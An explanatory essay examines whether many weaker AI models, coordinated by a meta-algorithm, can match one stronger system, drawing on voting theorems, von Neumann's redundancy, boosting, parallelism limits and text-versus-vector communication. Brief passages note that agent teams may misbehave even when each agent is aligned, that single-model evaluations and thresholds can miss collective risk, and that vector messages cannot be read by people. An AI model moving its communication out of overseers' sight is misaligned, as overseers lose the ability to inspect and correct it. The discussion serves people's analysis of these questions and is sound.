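# Can many weaker AI models, coordinated by a meta-algorithm, match one stronger system?

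## What it would mean for many weaker models to equal one stronger one

An AI collective is a group of AI models, or of running copies of one model, that work on a single problem under a common procedure. The models are its components, and the procedure is a meta-algorithm, which is an algorithm whose steps run other algorithms, in this case whole AI models. Whether a large enough collective of ordinary models could match one much better model depends a good deal on what counts as matching it.

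The components are usually large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. They read and write in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Training a model takes computation, and running it takes more each time. The computation used to run it is called inference compute, and it grows with the number of tokens and the number of copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how extra inference compute can make a model more capable than training alone did, for instance by letting it reason at length or by generating several answers and selecting one.

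An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. At each step the model reads the history of the task so far and picks an action, such as a web search. The system adds the action and its result to the history, and drops part of the history when it outgrows the context window. The paper counts a system as a single agent if one running copy of a model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one such loop. An agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft is therefore still one agent. This makes comparing single agents with teams harder than it looks, because a single agent can imitate much of what a team does by taking the roles in turn.

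### The four jobs of a meta-algorithm

A meta-algorithm splits a problem into parts (decomposition), assigns them to components, passes information between the components, combines their results, and checks the outcome. An ordinary program can do all this in a fixed sequence, or a model can do some or all of it, in which case the model is called an orchestrator. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes fixed workflows, where the designer sets the number of model calls in advance, from orchestrated ones, where a model sets it during the task.

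Suppose a company's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice and nobody knows why. The program has 500,000 lines, or about five million tokens at ten tokens a line. The available models have context windows of 200,000 tokens, so none of them can read the whole program at once. The meta-algorithm splits the code into 50 portions of 100,000 tokens, which leaves each component half its window for reasoning. It assigns each portion to a different component and instructs the components to report anything that could cause a double charge.

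The component with the payment code finds that the program sends a charge again if the bank has not answered within 30 seconds. The component with the network code finds that the connection to the bank stays open for 45 seconds. Each rule is sensible alone, but when the bank takes 40 seconds to answer, the first charge and the repeat both go through. The collective finds this fault only if both numbers reach the same place. If every component sends a 500-token report, an orchestrator receives 25,000 tokens instead of five million, and a report that short may well leave out a retry rule that looks normal.

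If the orchestrator does receive both numbers, it can propose the explanation, but something then has to check it. A test could do this by delaying the bank's answer to 40 seconds and counting the charges. Anything that checks a proposed answer is a verifier, whether it is a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The billing fault is easy to verify because the test takes little effort to run and its result is hard to dispute, but no such test exists for a business strategy.

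The fault was nearly missed because of limited communication bandwidth, the amount of usable information that can pass between components in a given time. This limit is one source of coordination overhead, the computation, time and lost information that come from working as a group. Kim and colleagues call this overhead a "coordination tax" and regard it as unavoidable, because a team has to compress what it knows into messages, while a single agent can draw on everything earlier in its memory at each step. That contrast holds for problems that fit into one context window. The billing program does not fit, so a single agent reading it in portions would also have to compress what it read into notes, and could drop the same 30-second rule.

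### Speed, numbers and quality

Much of the vocabulary for the larger question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but faster by several orders of magnitude; at ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across a wide range of fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

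Existing organisations are the closest thing we have to collective superintelligence, but they fall short of it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of a corporation, which can design every part of a smartphone because the job divides into pieces that people can handle, but can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people it employs. Bostrom's threshold is far above any firm, and he adds that humanity would not reach it even if the world's population grew by half. He defines the threshold relative to the present, so it rises as the world improves. A contributor to *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that a moving threshold is unlikely to mark a point where anything special happens. For AI collectives, it is more useful to ask whether the collective equals a particular single system.

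Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with the real Earth's technology for communication and coordination but a million times its population, about seven quadrillion people. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Its people work together no better than people on Earth do, but size alone is enough for Bostrom to count their civilisation as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence.

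The argument assumes that 700,000 geniuses would make roughly 700,000 times as much progress as one. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* disagreed, arguing that scientific activity grows with the number of scientists but the capacity to recognise and spread results does not. The participant added that the number of researchers whose papers get much attention grows far more slowly than the field. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Neither side offered evidence that could decide between the two explanations. If the first is even partly right, MegaEarth would struggle to spread its results, because it would have a million times as many discoveries but the same journals and conferences.

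Bostrom also suggests that gradually tighter integration might eventually turn a collective into a unified intellect, one large mind rather than an assemblage of small ones, and so into a quality superintelligence. (He means this functionally and leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious.) In his account, greater size can make up for looser integration, but he doesn't say how many more components it takes to offset a given loss of integration. He does think it likely that a superintelligence could solve some problems that no collective of ordinary humans could, however large. Whether a collective can replace quality of thought at all is a separate dispute.

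### Five levels of integration

For AI systems, integration can be defined fairly concretely as how much of their working state the components share. Five levels cover most of the range.

In a group that **pools independent answers**, each component works alone and passes on only its finished answer, sometimes with its reasoning. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three models from different providers analyse the same input in parallel, and another model compares their analyses and gives one answer. Kim and colleagues use a simpler version that joins the answers together without voting or cross-checking. If each of *n* components takes up to *k* steps, the group makes about *nk* model calls, compared with *k* for a single agent. Such a group does badly on the billing fault, because fifty verdicts of "no fault in this portion" contain neither the 30 nor the 45.

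**An orchestrator with workers.** The orchestrator sends instructions to the workers, which report back to it and do not communicate with each other. *InconLens* (2026) describes an orchestrator that breaks the request into intermediate goals, hands out subtasks, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. With *r* rounds, the number of calls rises to about *rnk*, plus the orchestrator's own. The extra rounds can help a lot. After a fruitless first round on the billing program, the orchestrator could ask every worker for all the time limits in its portion, and the two numbers would arrive side by side. But everything has to pass through the orchestrator's context window. At 500 tokens a report, a window of 200,000 tokens holds 400 reports and nothing else, so a larger team needs shorter reports or a layer of intermediate orchestrators.

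Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about central direction. They argue that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. This may become possible for models with far larger context windows or a better way to communicate than text.

**Shared memory and free messaging.** Any component can write to a common store, read what others have written, and message another component directly. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes a design with a manager, a global memory for all the workers, a private memory for each, and messages between peers. The component with the network code could then read the notes on the payment code and detect the conflict without the orchestrator's help. But this design can require much more reading. If each of the 50 components reads the other 49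 reports, the group reads about 1.2 million tokens a round, against 25,000 when only an orchestrator reads them. The number of pairs that could exchange messages grows roughly with the square of the group's size, reaching 1,225 for 50 components. In the fully decentralised teams that Kim and colleagues define, every component can message every other over *d* rounds of debate, and each has to store its own record of the debate.

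**Shared internal states.** So far, the models have exchanged only text. Inside a model, each token corresponds to long lists of numbers, which models could exchange directly. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. These figures don't show how much of that information a second model could use, and models that were not trained together will generally encode the same content differently. Copies of one model avoid this problem and can even share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical systems could pool the numerical corrections that training makes to a network, at high bandwidth.

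In **one trained network**, a single training process adjusts all the parts together, including the connections between them. Training also determines what the parts send each other, so nobody specifies a message format. The network still splits up work and combines results in some form, but this is part of what it has learned, and nobody can take out a component and run it alone as a working model. Bostrom's terms fit this boundary, since he reserves "collective intelligence" for parallel work by autonomous intellects and excludes parallel work by computer chips. A large model spread over thousands of processors is therefore one system. Bandwidth still matters at this level. Genewein and colleagues note that as models grow, moving data between chips and memory can take more time than calculating.

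Real systems mix these levels. A team of models under an orchestrator may also keep a shared file of notes, and each model in the team is a single trained network.

### Three yardsticks

"As good as one stronger system" can mean at least three things, and a group of weaker models can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

The least demanding meaning is that many copies of a model finish as soon as one faster copy of it would. If a component needs ten minutes for its portion of the billing program, 50 of them working at once need about ten minutes plus the time for combining, while a single copy doing all the portions needs more than eight hours. The 50 equal one copy running at 50 times the speed only if the work divides evenly and no part has to wait for another, which is rare. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who finds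 a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Finishing sooner also doesn't mean using fewer tokens. Genewein and colleagues describe larger groups of agents as trading elapsed time against the total number of tokens.

A stricter test is whether the collective scores higher than a single system allowed the same total compute. A team of ten must then beat one agent that can use ten times as much compute as each team member. Kim and colleagues approximate this by matching the maximum total number of steps, so each team member gets fewer steps than the lone agent. Compute is only roughly equal because a step that rereads a long history takes more compute than one that rereads a short history.

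Even then, the single system could be the same model reasoning for longer, or a larger model that uses as much compute in one run as the many small runs combined. The weaker models might beat the first but not the second. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether adding agents uses compute more or less efficiently than making individual models larger. Comparing only inference compute also favours the larger model, because it leaves out the compute used to train that model. Somebody who has only the weaker model and can't train a better one may not care which approach is more efficient.

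Such a person cares about the third yardstick, which is solving problems that no component could solve. The stronger system here is a more capable model that solves the problem by itself, and the collective may use far more computation than that model does. A single failure shows very little about what a component could solve, because a component that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. Pooling such attempts is valuable when a good verifier can pick out the success, but it makes a rare ability dependable rather than adding a new one. The strict version of the claim therefore requires problems that a component working alone has practically no chance of solving, however often it tries.

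Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They allow that such a system might itself consist of millions of running copies, so at this level the one stronger system may also be a group.

Researchers of catastrophic risk care about this question because, if enough copies of a weaker model can match a stronger one, testing the weaker model alone understates the danger, as does a legal threshold that applies only to single models. A team of agents may also behave badly even if each agent behaves well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies how far the alignment of one agent, meaning its training to act as its developers intend, carries over to a team of agents built on the same model.

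## What theorems say about building strong systems from weak parts

Mathematicians have proved that a group of mediocre parts can be far more dependable than any one of them. The best-known proofs concern voters (1785), machine components (1956) and learning algorithms (1990). Each proof holds only under certain conditions about how the parts fail, and a group of AI models can easily violate those conditions.

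### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers, one of them right, by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. All voters have the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. They vote independently of each other and of any outside influence, and each picks exactly one answer. Under these conditions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

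If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Over many tosses the share of right answers settles near 60 per cent, so the majority is almost always right. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, larger groups do worse. A majority of 11 is right 25 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent, so the best group is a single voter. Voters who are right 51 per cent of the time need a group of about 10,000 to reach 98 per cent, because a margin above 50 per cent that is one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many voters.

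Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry points out that shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot, noisy room make votes correlate. Theorists have tried to repair the jury theorem by considering each set of circumstances separately, since votes can be independent once the shared influences are fixed. But some circumstances are misleading, and in those the typical voter is more often wrong than right. The theorem's assumptions of independence and competence are therefore rarely plausible together.

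Suppose that 80 per cent of the questions are straightforward, and each component answers 70 per cent of those correctly. The other 20 per cent are misleading, and each component answers only 20 per cent of those correctly. Overall, each component is right 60 per cent of the time, as in Condorcet's case, and a majority of 11 is right 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as in his. A majority of 101 reaches 80 per cent because it gets nearly every straightforward question right but nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Adding more components would not improve on that.

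Most questions put to AI models have more than two possible answers, which makes voting easier. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a version of the theorem in which the most common answer wins. The right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one by some margin γ, and the number of votes required grows with 1/γ². A component that is right 30 per cent of the time is good enough if no wrong answer comes up more than 20 per cent of the time. But counting votes requires answers that can match, and two correct proofs or programs rarely agree word for word.

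### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Hard problems take many steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. A component that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, and a chain of 3,000 steps about once in 12 trillion. Voting on the final answer does not help here, because almost every voter gets it wrong. Taking a majority of five independent votes at every step cuts the chance of an error at each step from one in 100 to about one in 100,000, and the 3,000-step chain then succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

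This meets the strict standard of solving a problem that a component has practically no chance of solving alone, and it takes only 15,000 model calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* uses the same theorem to make the general point that the number of votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. One copy of the model could cast all five votes in sequence, so the gain comes more from the procedure than from the number of copies.

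The calculation assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, let every part fail, including the parts that do the counting. His basic part takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share, but with probability ε it outputs the opposite. He proposed running three copies of a machine on the same data and sending their outputs through such a part. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result is wrong with probability

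ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The second term is the chance that at least two copies are wrong, adjusted for the cases in which the counting part happens to reverse the mistake. With ε at 1 per cent and η at 10 per cent, the first round of voting reduces the error to 3.7 per cent. A second round of triplication brings it to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds settle at just over 1 per cent, since the last part can always fail. With ε at 20 per cent, the same procedure makes things worse. The error climbs from 10 per cent to 22, then 27, then 31, and drifts toward 50, at which point the output carries no information. The dividing line is an ε of one sixth. (For a vote among five inputs, the same reasoning gives about 23 per cent; *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's bound to larger majorities in general.)

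One sixth is the limit under the most favourable conditions. In a real network, different inputs to a part often carry different messages, so their errors add up instead of being outvoted. Von Neumann's first rigorous construction therefore needs parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. It also triples the number of parts with each additional step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

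His second construction needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message. The bundle counts as yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and as no if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, an extra stage shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among small groups of them, which moves a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. The limit for ε is 1.07 per cent in this construction. With parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in only a few operations per ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and called this impractical for the technology of his day.

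Once a machine is that redundant, making it larger requires little extra redundancy per part. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) gives the modern statement of the result, which is that redundancy must grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which applies these ideas to populations of small language models, argues that von Neumann's result is deeper than Condorcet's because correcting errors between steps makes longer computations possible, while a vote at the end does not.

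AI collectives have an advantage over von Neumann's machines because an ordinary program can count votes almost without error. The threshold on ε therefore matters less when the answers are short and easy to compare than when they are long texts that only another model can combine, since that model also makes mistakes.

### Boosting

A different approach trains the parts to correct each other. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is almost always right. Running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote does not work in general, because the resulting rules may all make the same mistakes.

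Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that weak learners can be combined into a strong one. His method trains a first rule on ordinary examples. It trains a second on examples chosen so that the first rule is right exactly half the time, which forces the learner to find something the first rule missed. It trains a third only on examples where the first two disagree, then takes a majority vote of the three. If each rule is wrong with probability *a* on the examples it was trained for, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³, which is the error rate for a majority vote of three independent voters. Schapire's proof doesn't assume independence, because the choice of examples prevents the rules from all failing in the same places.

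The method then treats the vote as a new, better learner and repeats the process. An error of 40 per cent falls to 35, 28, 20, 10, 3 and finally 0.2 per cent after six rounds, which requires training 3⁶ = 729 rules.

AdaBoost, a later and more practical method, needs no such nesting. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, compare it to a gambler who asks a racing expert about one set of races after another. The expert can't state a complete betting strategy, but can offer a rough rule for each set, such as backing the horse with the most recent wins. For questions with two possible answers, AdaBoost works as follows:

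1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples. Add up the weights of the examples that the new rule gets wrong, and call the total ε.
3. Give the rule a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that a more accurate rule counts for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that the rule got wrong by e^α and of each one it got right by e^−α. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
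5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for *T* rounds, and answer new questions by a weighted vote of all *T* rules.

With ten examples, each starts with a weight of 0.1. If the first rule gets four of them wrong, ε is 0.4 and the rule's voting weight is about 0.2. After rescaling, the four examples it got wrong have weights of 0.125 each and the other six about 0.083 each, so each group has a total weight of one half. The first rule would do no better than chance on the reweighted examples, so the next rule has to differ from it to beat chance.

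If every rule beats chance by at least γ, meaning that its weighted error is at most ½ − γ, the combined vote after *T* rounds misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2γ²*T*) of the training examples. With γ = 0.1, or a weighted error of at most 40 per cent, 231 rounds reduce the bound to about 1 per cent. With γ = 0.01, this takes about 23,000 rounds. A tenfold smaller edge therefore requires about a hundred times as many rounds, the same scaling as in Condorcet's theorem.

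The bound covers only the training examples. Freund and Schapire report that boosting often does well on new cases, and sometimes keeps improving on them after the training error has reached zero. It can fail if there is too little data, or if the rules are too complex or too weak. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) describes a proof that boosting separately on five parts of the data and taking a majority vote of the five results achieves the best possible average error up to a constant factor, which AdaBoost alone does not.

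Boosting's definition of a weak learner is more demanding than the word "weak" suggests, because the learner must beat chance on every possible weighting of the examples, including one that puts all the weight on the cases that every earlier rule got wrong. Schapire points out that if no algorithm can learn a subject to 99.9 per cent accuracy, then none can do even slightly better than guessing on every selection of examples from it. Many people would call a model weak if it answers easy questions well and fails on all the hard ones, but boosting does not help such a model. Using copies of a fixed model also loses the main benefit of boosting, which comes from training later rules on the mistakes of earlier ones.

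Large numbers of components don't speed up boosting much either, since each round needs the result of the one before. In *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024) showed that reducing the number of rounds by a factor *R* takes a number of training runs per round that grows exponentially with *R*, and proved that no method can do much better across most of the range. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) had already established that even a slight reduction requires exponentially many runs. A thousand machines may therefore finish hardly sooner than one, an example of the limit on parallel work described by Amdahl's law.

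### When components share their errors

Condorcet and von Neumann both need independent errors, and there is a simple formula for what happens without them. Suppose *n* components estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For independent components it would be σ²/*n*, so the group is worth only

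*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent components. With ρ = 0.2, ten components are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, in this case five, however many components join. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of equivalence in a more general model of dependent sources. As for AI models, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula to estimate that nine language models judging the same texts were worth about two independent votes.

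For majority votes, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the formula as an approximation, treating the group as a smaller number of independent voters. With ρ = 0.2, the majority vote of an unlimited number of voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, would then be right about 68 per cent of the time. If the voters were independent, Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority's accuracy would approach 100 per cent as the group grew.

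In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) model each voter's judgement as a mix of a component that all voters share and a private one. Adding voters averages away only the private component, which puts a ceiling on the accuracy of majority voting. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time and half the variance in their judgements is shared, a majority vote among infinitely many voters is still wrong about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single voter.

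The pairwise correlation alone does not determine how often a majority vote is right. In the earlier example with straightforward and misleading questions, ρ is one sixth and the approximation gives a ceiling of 69 per cent, although the true ceiling is 80. The approximation can also be too high. If the components always answer the same third of the questions correctly and get each of the others right 40 per cent of the time, each is again right 60 per cent of the time overall. Here ρ is one third, and the approximation gives 64 per cent for a very large group. Such a group actually gets all the harder questions wrong and is right only 33 per cent of the time, far less often than one component alone. Predicting how a collective will vote therefore requires knowing which questions its components fail on together.

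Von Neumann recognised this danger in his own machines. He included a shuffling stage to keep the errors in a bundle random, and he warned that if signals return to the part they came from, the machine can preserve a mistake instead of correcting it by majority vote. A team of agents that shares a notes file has a similar loop, because an error in the file can influence every later vote. Adding copies does not fix errors that have a common source. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* finds that extra copies do not increase its redundant network's tolerance of systematic errors.

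A verifier can get around the limit on voting, because it can pick out a right answer that most components missed. *Odds Law* (2026) measures a verifier by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it accepts a right answer than a wrong one. If one proposed answer in ten is right, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, half of the accepted answers are right. A second check of the same quality raises that to 90 per cent, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the verifiers are two models that tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds much less.

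### The split that the theorems take for granted

In Condorcet's theorem, every voter answers the whole question. Boosting needs examples with known answers, and every rule must be able to attempt any of them. Von Neumann's parts perform different operations, but his procedure starts with a complete design for the machine that assumes every part is perfect, then replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. He doubted that the nervous system works this way, and said that his machines "follow too slavishly a fixed plan of construction".

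The double-charging fault in the billing program from the previous section meets none of these conditions. Each of the 50 components reads a different part of the code, so they are not voting on a question that all of them can answer. Von Neumann's methods could make the search reliable if somebody had already laid out the steps: list every time limit in the program, compare those that affect the same payment, and test any that conflict. But somebody would have to suspect that two time limits might conflict to write those steps, and by then they would have solved most of the problem. On an open research problem, nobody may know the steps. These theorems don't provide them or guarantee that the problem can be divided into steps small enough for the components.

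## Theoretical limits on splitting work and on communication

Even when we know how to divide a problem, a larger group finishes sooner only if its members can work on the parts at the same time, and it does better work only if each member gets the results it needs from the others. Both conditions limit the useful size of a group, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the best-known limit on parallel work. Suppose that *s* components can share a fraction *p* of a task equally, while the rest has to happen in sequence. The group then finishes faster than a single component by a factor of

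1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Adding components shrinks only the second term, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). This ceiling is 20 times if 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, and 2 times if 50 per cent can. In the 95 per cent case, 20 components are about 10 times as fast as one, 100 are 17 times as fast, and 1,000 are not quite 20 times as fast. For a million components to achieve half their combined speed, the sequential part has to be about a millionth of the task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that these ceilings apply even without any coordination overhead, and the teams of up to five agents in their coding tests generally stayed below them.

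Amdahl's formula assumes a task of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If the sequential part takes 5 per cent of the group's time regardless of problem size, 1,000 components do about 950 times as much work as one component could in the same time. A huge collective may therefore be useful for screening a million candidate drugs but do little to reach the next line of a proof sooner.

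How much of a task is sequential depends on its structure. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) works this out for three simple tasks in which each agent holds an equal part of the input. The agents are idealised transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

In the lookup task, agents split up a long list to search for one entry. Only the agent that finds the entry needs to report, so the time and the number of messages stay the same however many agents share the list. The team can search a list too long for one context window, but it is no faster than a single agent that could read the whole list.

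The second task is to decide whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. With a million digits and 1,000 agents, each agent works through 1,000 digits, and the team then combines the results in pairs over ten rounds. This takes roughly 1,010 steps instead of a million, but requires about 1,000 messages.

Work is hard to split when it requires following a chain of facts. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", a team has to find the friend before it can look up the boss. A chain of *k* such links takes about *k* steps with any number of agents, and about *k* messages if different agents hold the facts. Extra agents only add to the total computation, because every agent searches at every step.

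Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved two general results. First, a single agent can imitate any team by playing each member in turn, with the same total computation up to a constant factor, if its context window can hold everything the team reads. A team can therefore finish sooner, but it can't greatly reduce the total computation. Second, a team can't save time without communicating more. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages, regardless of the input's length and the number of agents sharing it, a single agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps.

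But communication can help far more than extra votes. In the odd-or-even task, suppose each voter sees the whole string but can take only a number of reasoning steps proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. A majority vote needs a number of voters that grows exponentially with some power of the length, while a team that combines partial results needs only one agent per digit.

### How much each component can read

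If every component can communicate directly with every other, a group of *n* needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 499,500 for 1,000 components and about 500 billion for a million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this quadratic growth among the drawbacks of decentralised teams. The alternative it gives is a tree, in which every component except the top one reports to one component above it. A tree needs only *n* − 1 links, but it has to compress information at every level.

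How much each component can read limits a group more tightly than the links between components, which cost almost nothing. The 200,000-token window from the billing example holds only 200 reports of 1,000 tokens, so if all the components read each other's reports, the group can have only about 200 components.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this into a formula for groups whose members debate a question. Each member's room for reasoning is

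*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*,

where *W* is the context window, *q* the length of the question, *m* the average length of a message and *c* a fixed overhead. Take a window of 4,000 tokens, with 400 tokens for the question and overhead and messages of 400 tokens. A group of five leaves each member 2,000 tokens for reasoning, and a group of ten leaves none. Accuracy first rises with the size of the group because there are more votes, then falls because the members can't finish their reasoning. In one setting with a small model and school mathematics problems, the theory put the best size at about five, and a group of eight already had too little room to think. With a generous window the cost of reading nearly disappears, and correlated errors become the main limit.

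A tree can grow much larger than a debating group. Suppose a million workers each write a report of 1,000 tokens, and each orchestrator can read 200 reports. They need 5,000 orchestrators to read the reports, another 25 to read those orchestrators' summaries, and one at the top. Three layers are enough because each layer multiplies the possible number of workers by 200. If every orchestrator keeps half its window free for reasoning, three layers can still handle 100 × 100 × 100 workers, which is a million.

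The tree adds little delay, but its summaries discard nearly everything the workers write. The workers write a billion tokens and the top orchestrator reads 25,000, or one token for every 40 workers. A detail that looks ordinary has about a 1 in 200 chance of being kept in each of the two summaries between the workers' reports and the top orchestrator, so only about 1 in 40,000 such details reach it.

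Good judgement improves these odds considerably. If the worker and both orchestrators on the way each identify an important detail 90 per cent of the time, the detail reaches the top 73 per cent of the time. The billing fault from the first section involves two details, the 30-second and the 45-second limit. If they start in distant branches of the tree, both reach the top about 53 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because neither limit looks important on its own.

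### What repeated summaries lose

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured the damage from repeated compression. In its experiments, successive agents explored a simulated world, and each left its successor a 300-character note. A fresh agent with the complete record of earlier work did about as well as the agent that had done the work, so the loss came from the notes and not from changing agents. In the worlds with the largest losses, writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record caused 70 per cent of the loss for one GPT-6-generation model and 82 per cent for another. For a weaker model the share was only 40 per cent, because it was also poor at summarising a full record.

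Each time a summary is rewritten, it can lose an early fact that later rewrites can't recover. *ConCise* (2026) therefore adds a new conclusion to a list each round and never rewrites the earlier entries. This prevents the gradual loss, but the top of a million-worker tree could not use such a list, because it would soon overflow the context window, which the summaries were meant to prevent.

The loss may slow in later layers, so a tall tree may lose less than a constant rate would imply. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts along chains of AI agents and found that the loss was rapid at first and that the texts then stabilised. But the chains preserved the structure of a text better than its expressions of doubt, so a tentative finding may reach the top orchestrator as a firm one.

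Some losses come from bad planning rather than lack of room. *OrchBench* (2026) tests in simulation how well models plan the division of work, and counts the results that a plan fails to send to an agent that needs them. With ten tasks, the worst planner missed an average of 0.43 transfers. With 100 tasks, the worst missed 22.7 and the best missed 0.07. At that size, the quality of the outcome consistently correlated with the share of successful transfers, but had almost no correlation with the number of agents. A good orchestrator can therefore avoid many of these losses, at least with 100 tasks, though this may not extend to a million workers.

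### Text compared with internal vectors

A channel with more capacity would let models leave less out of their summaries. At 17 bits a token, a 1,000-token report carries no more than about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes. An internal vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much as a token. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems that exchange such internal states, notes that choosing a token discards the alternatives and the probabilities the model assigned to them.

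The full 131,000 bits would be usable only if the sender could set every bit to mean something and the receiver could tell every value apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) estimates the usable amount by multiplying the number of effective dimensions by the bits each can carry. If a vector had 500 such dimensions with four distinguishable levels each, or two bits per dimension, it would carry 1,000 bits, however many digits the computer stored. The usable amount also depends on how well one model encodes the information and how well the other reads it.

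Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can recover from a vector in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. For each text, they searched for a vector that would make an unchanged language model reproduce the text. A vector of 2,048 numbers can hold 32,768 bits, but in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, it supplied only about 2,120 bits about the text, or 6 per cent of its capacity. If the same share held for a vector of 8,192 numbers, it would supply about 8,500 bits, which is the maximum that 500 tokens could carry.

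That is still a large advantage over text. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book. Ordinary prose needs far fewer than 17 bits a token, since a good model can predict much of it. But each text required its own lengthy search for a suitable vector. Kuratov and colleagues report that models trained to encode texts into vectors typically compress them by a factor of no more than about ten without loss. The advantage over text therefore shrinks from 8,000 times in theory to perhaps 500 with a lengthy search and 10 with a practical encoder. Reproducing a text also doesn't show that the receiver can reason with its contents.

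*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calculates larger theoretical gains, of 236 to 471 times for three models, but these are also upper limits on what the vectors could express. Another drawback of exchanging vectors instead of text is that people can't read the messages to find out what went wrong.

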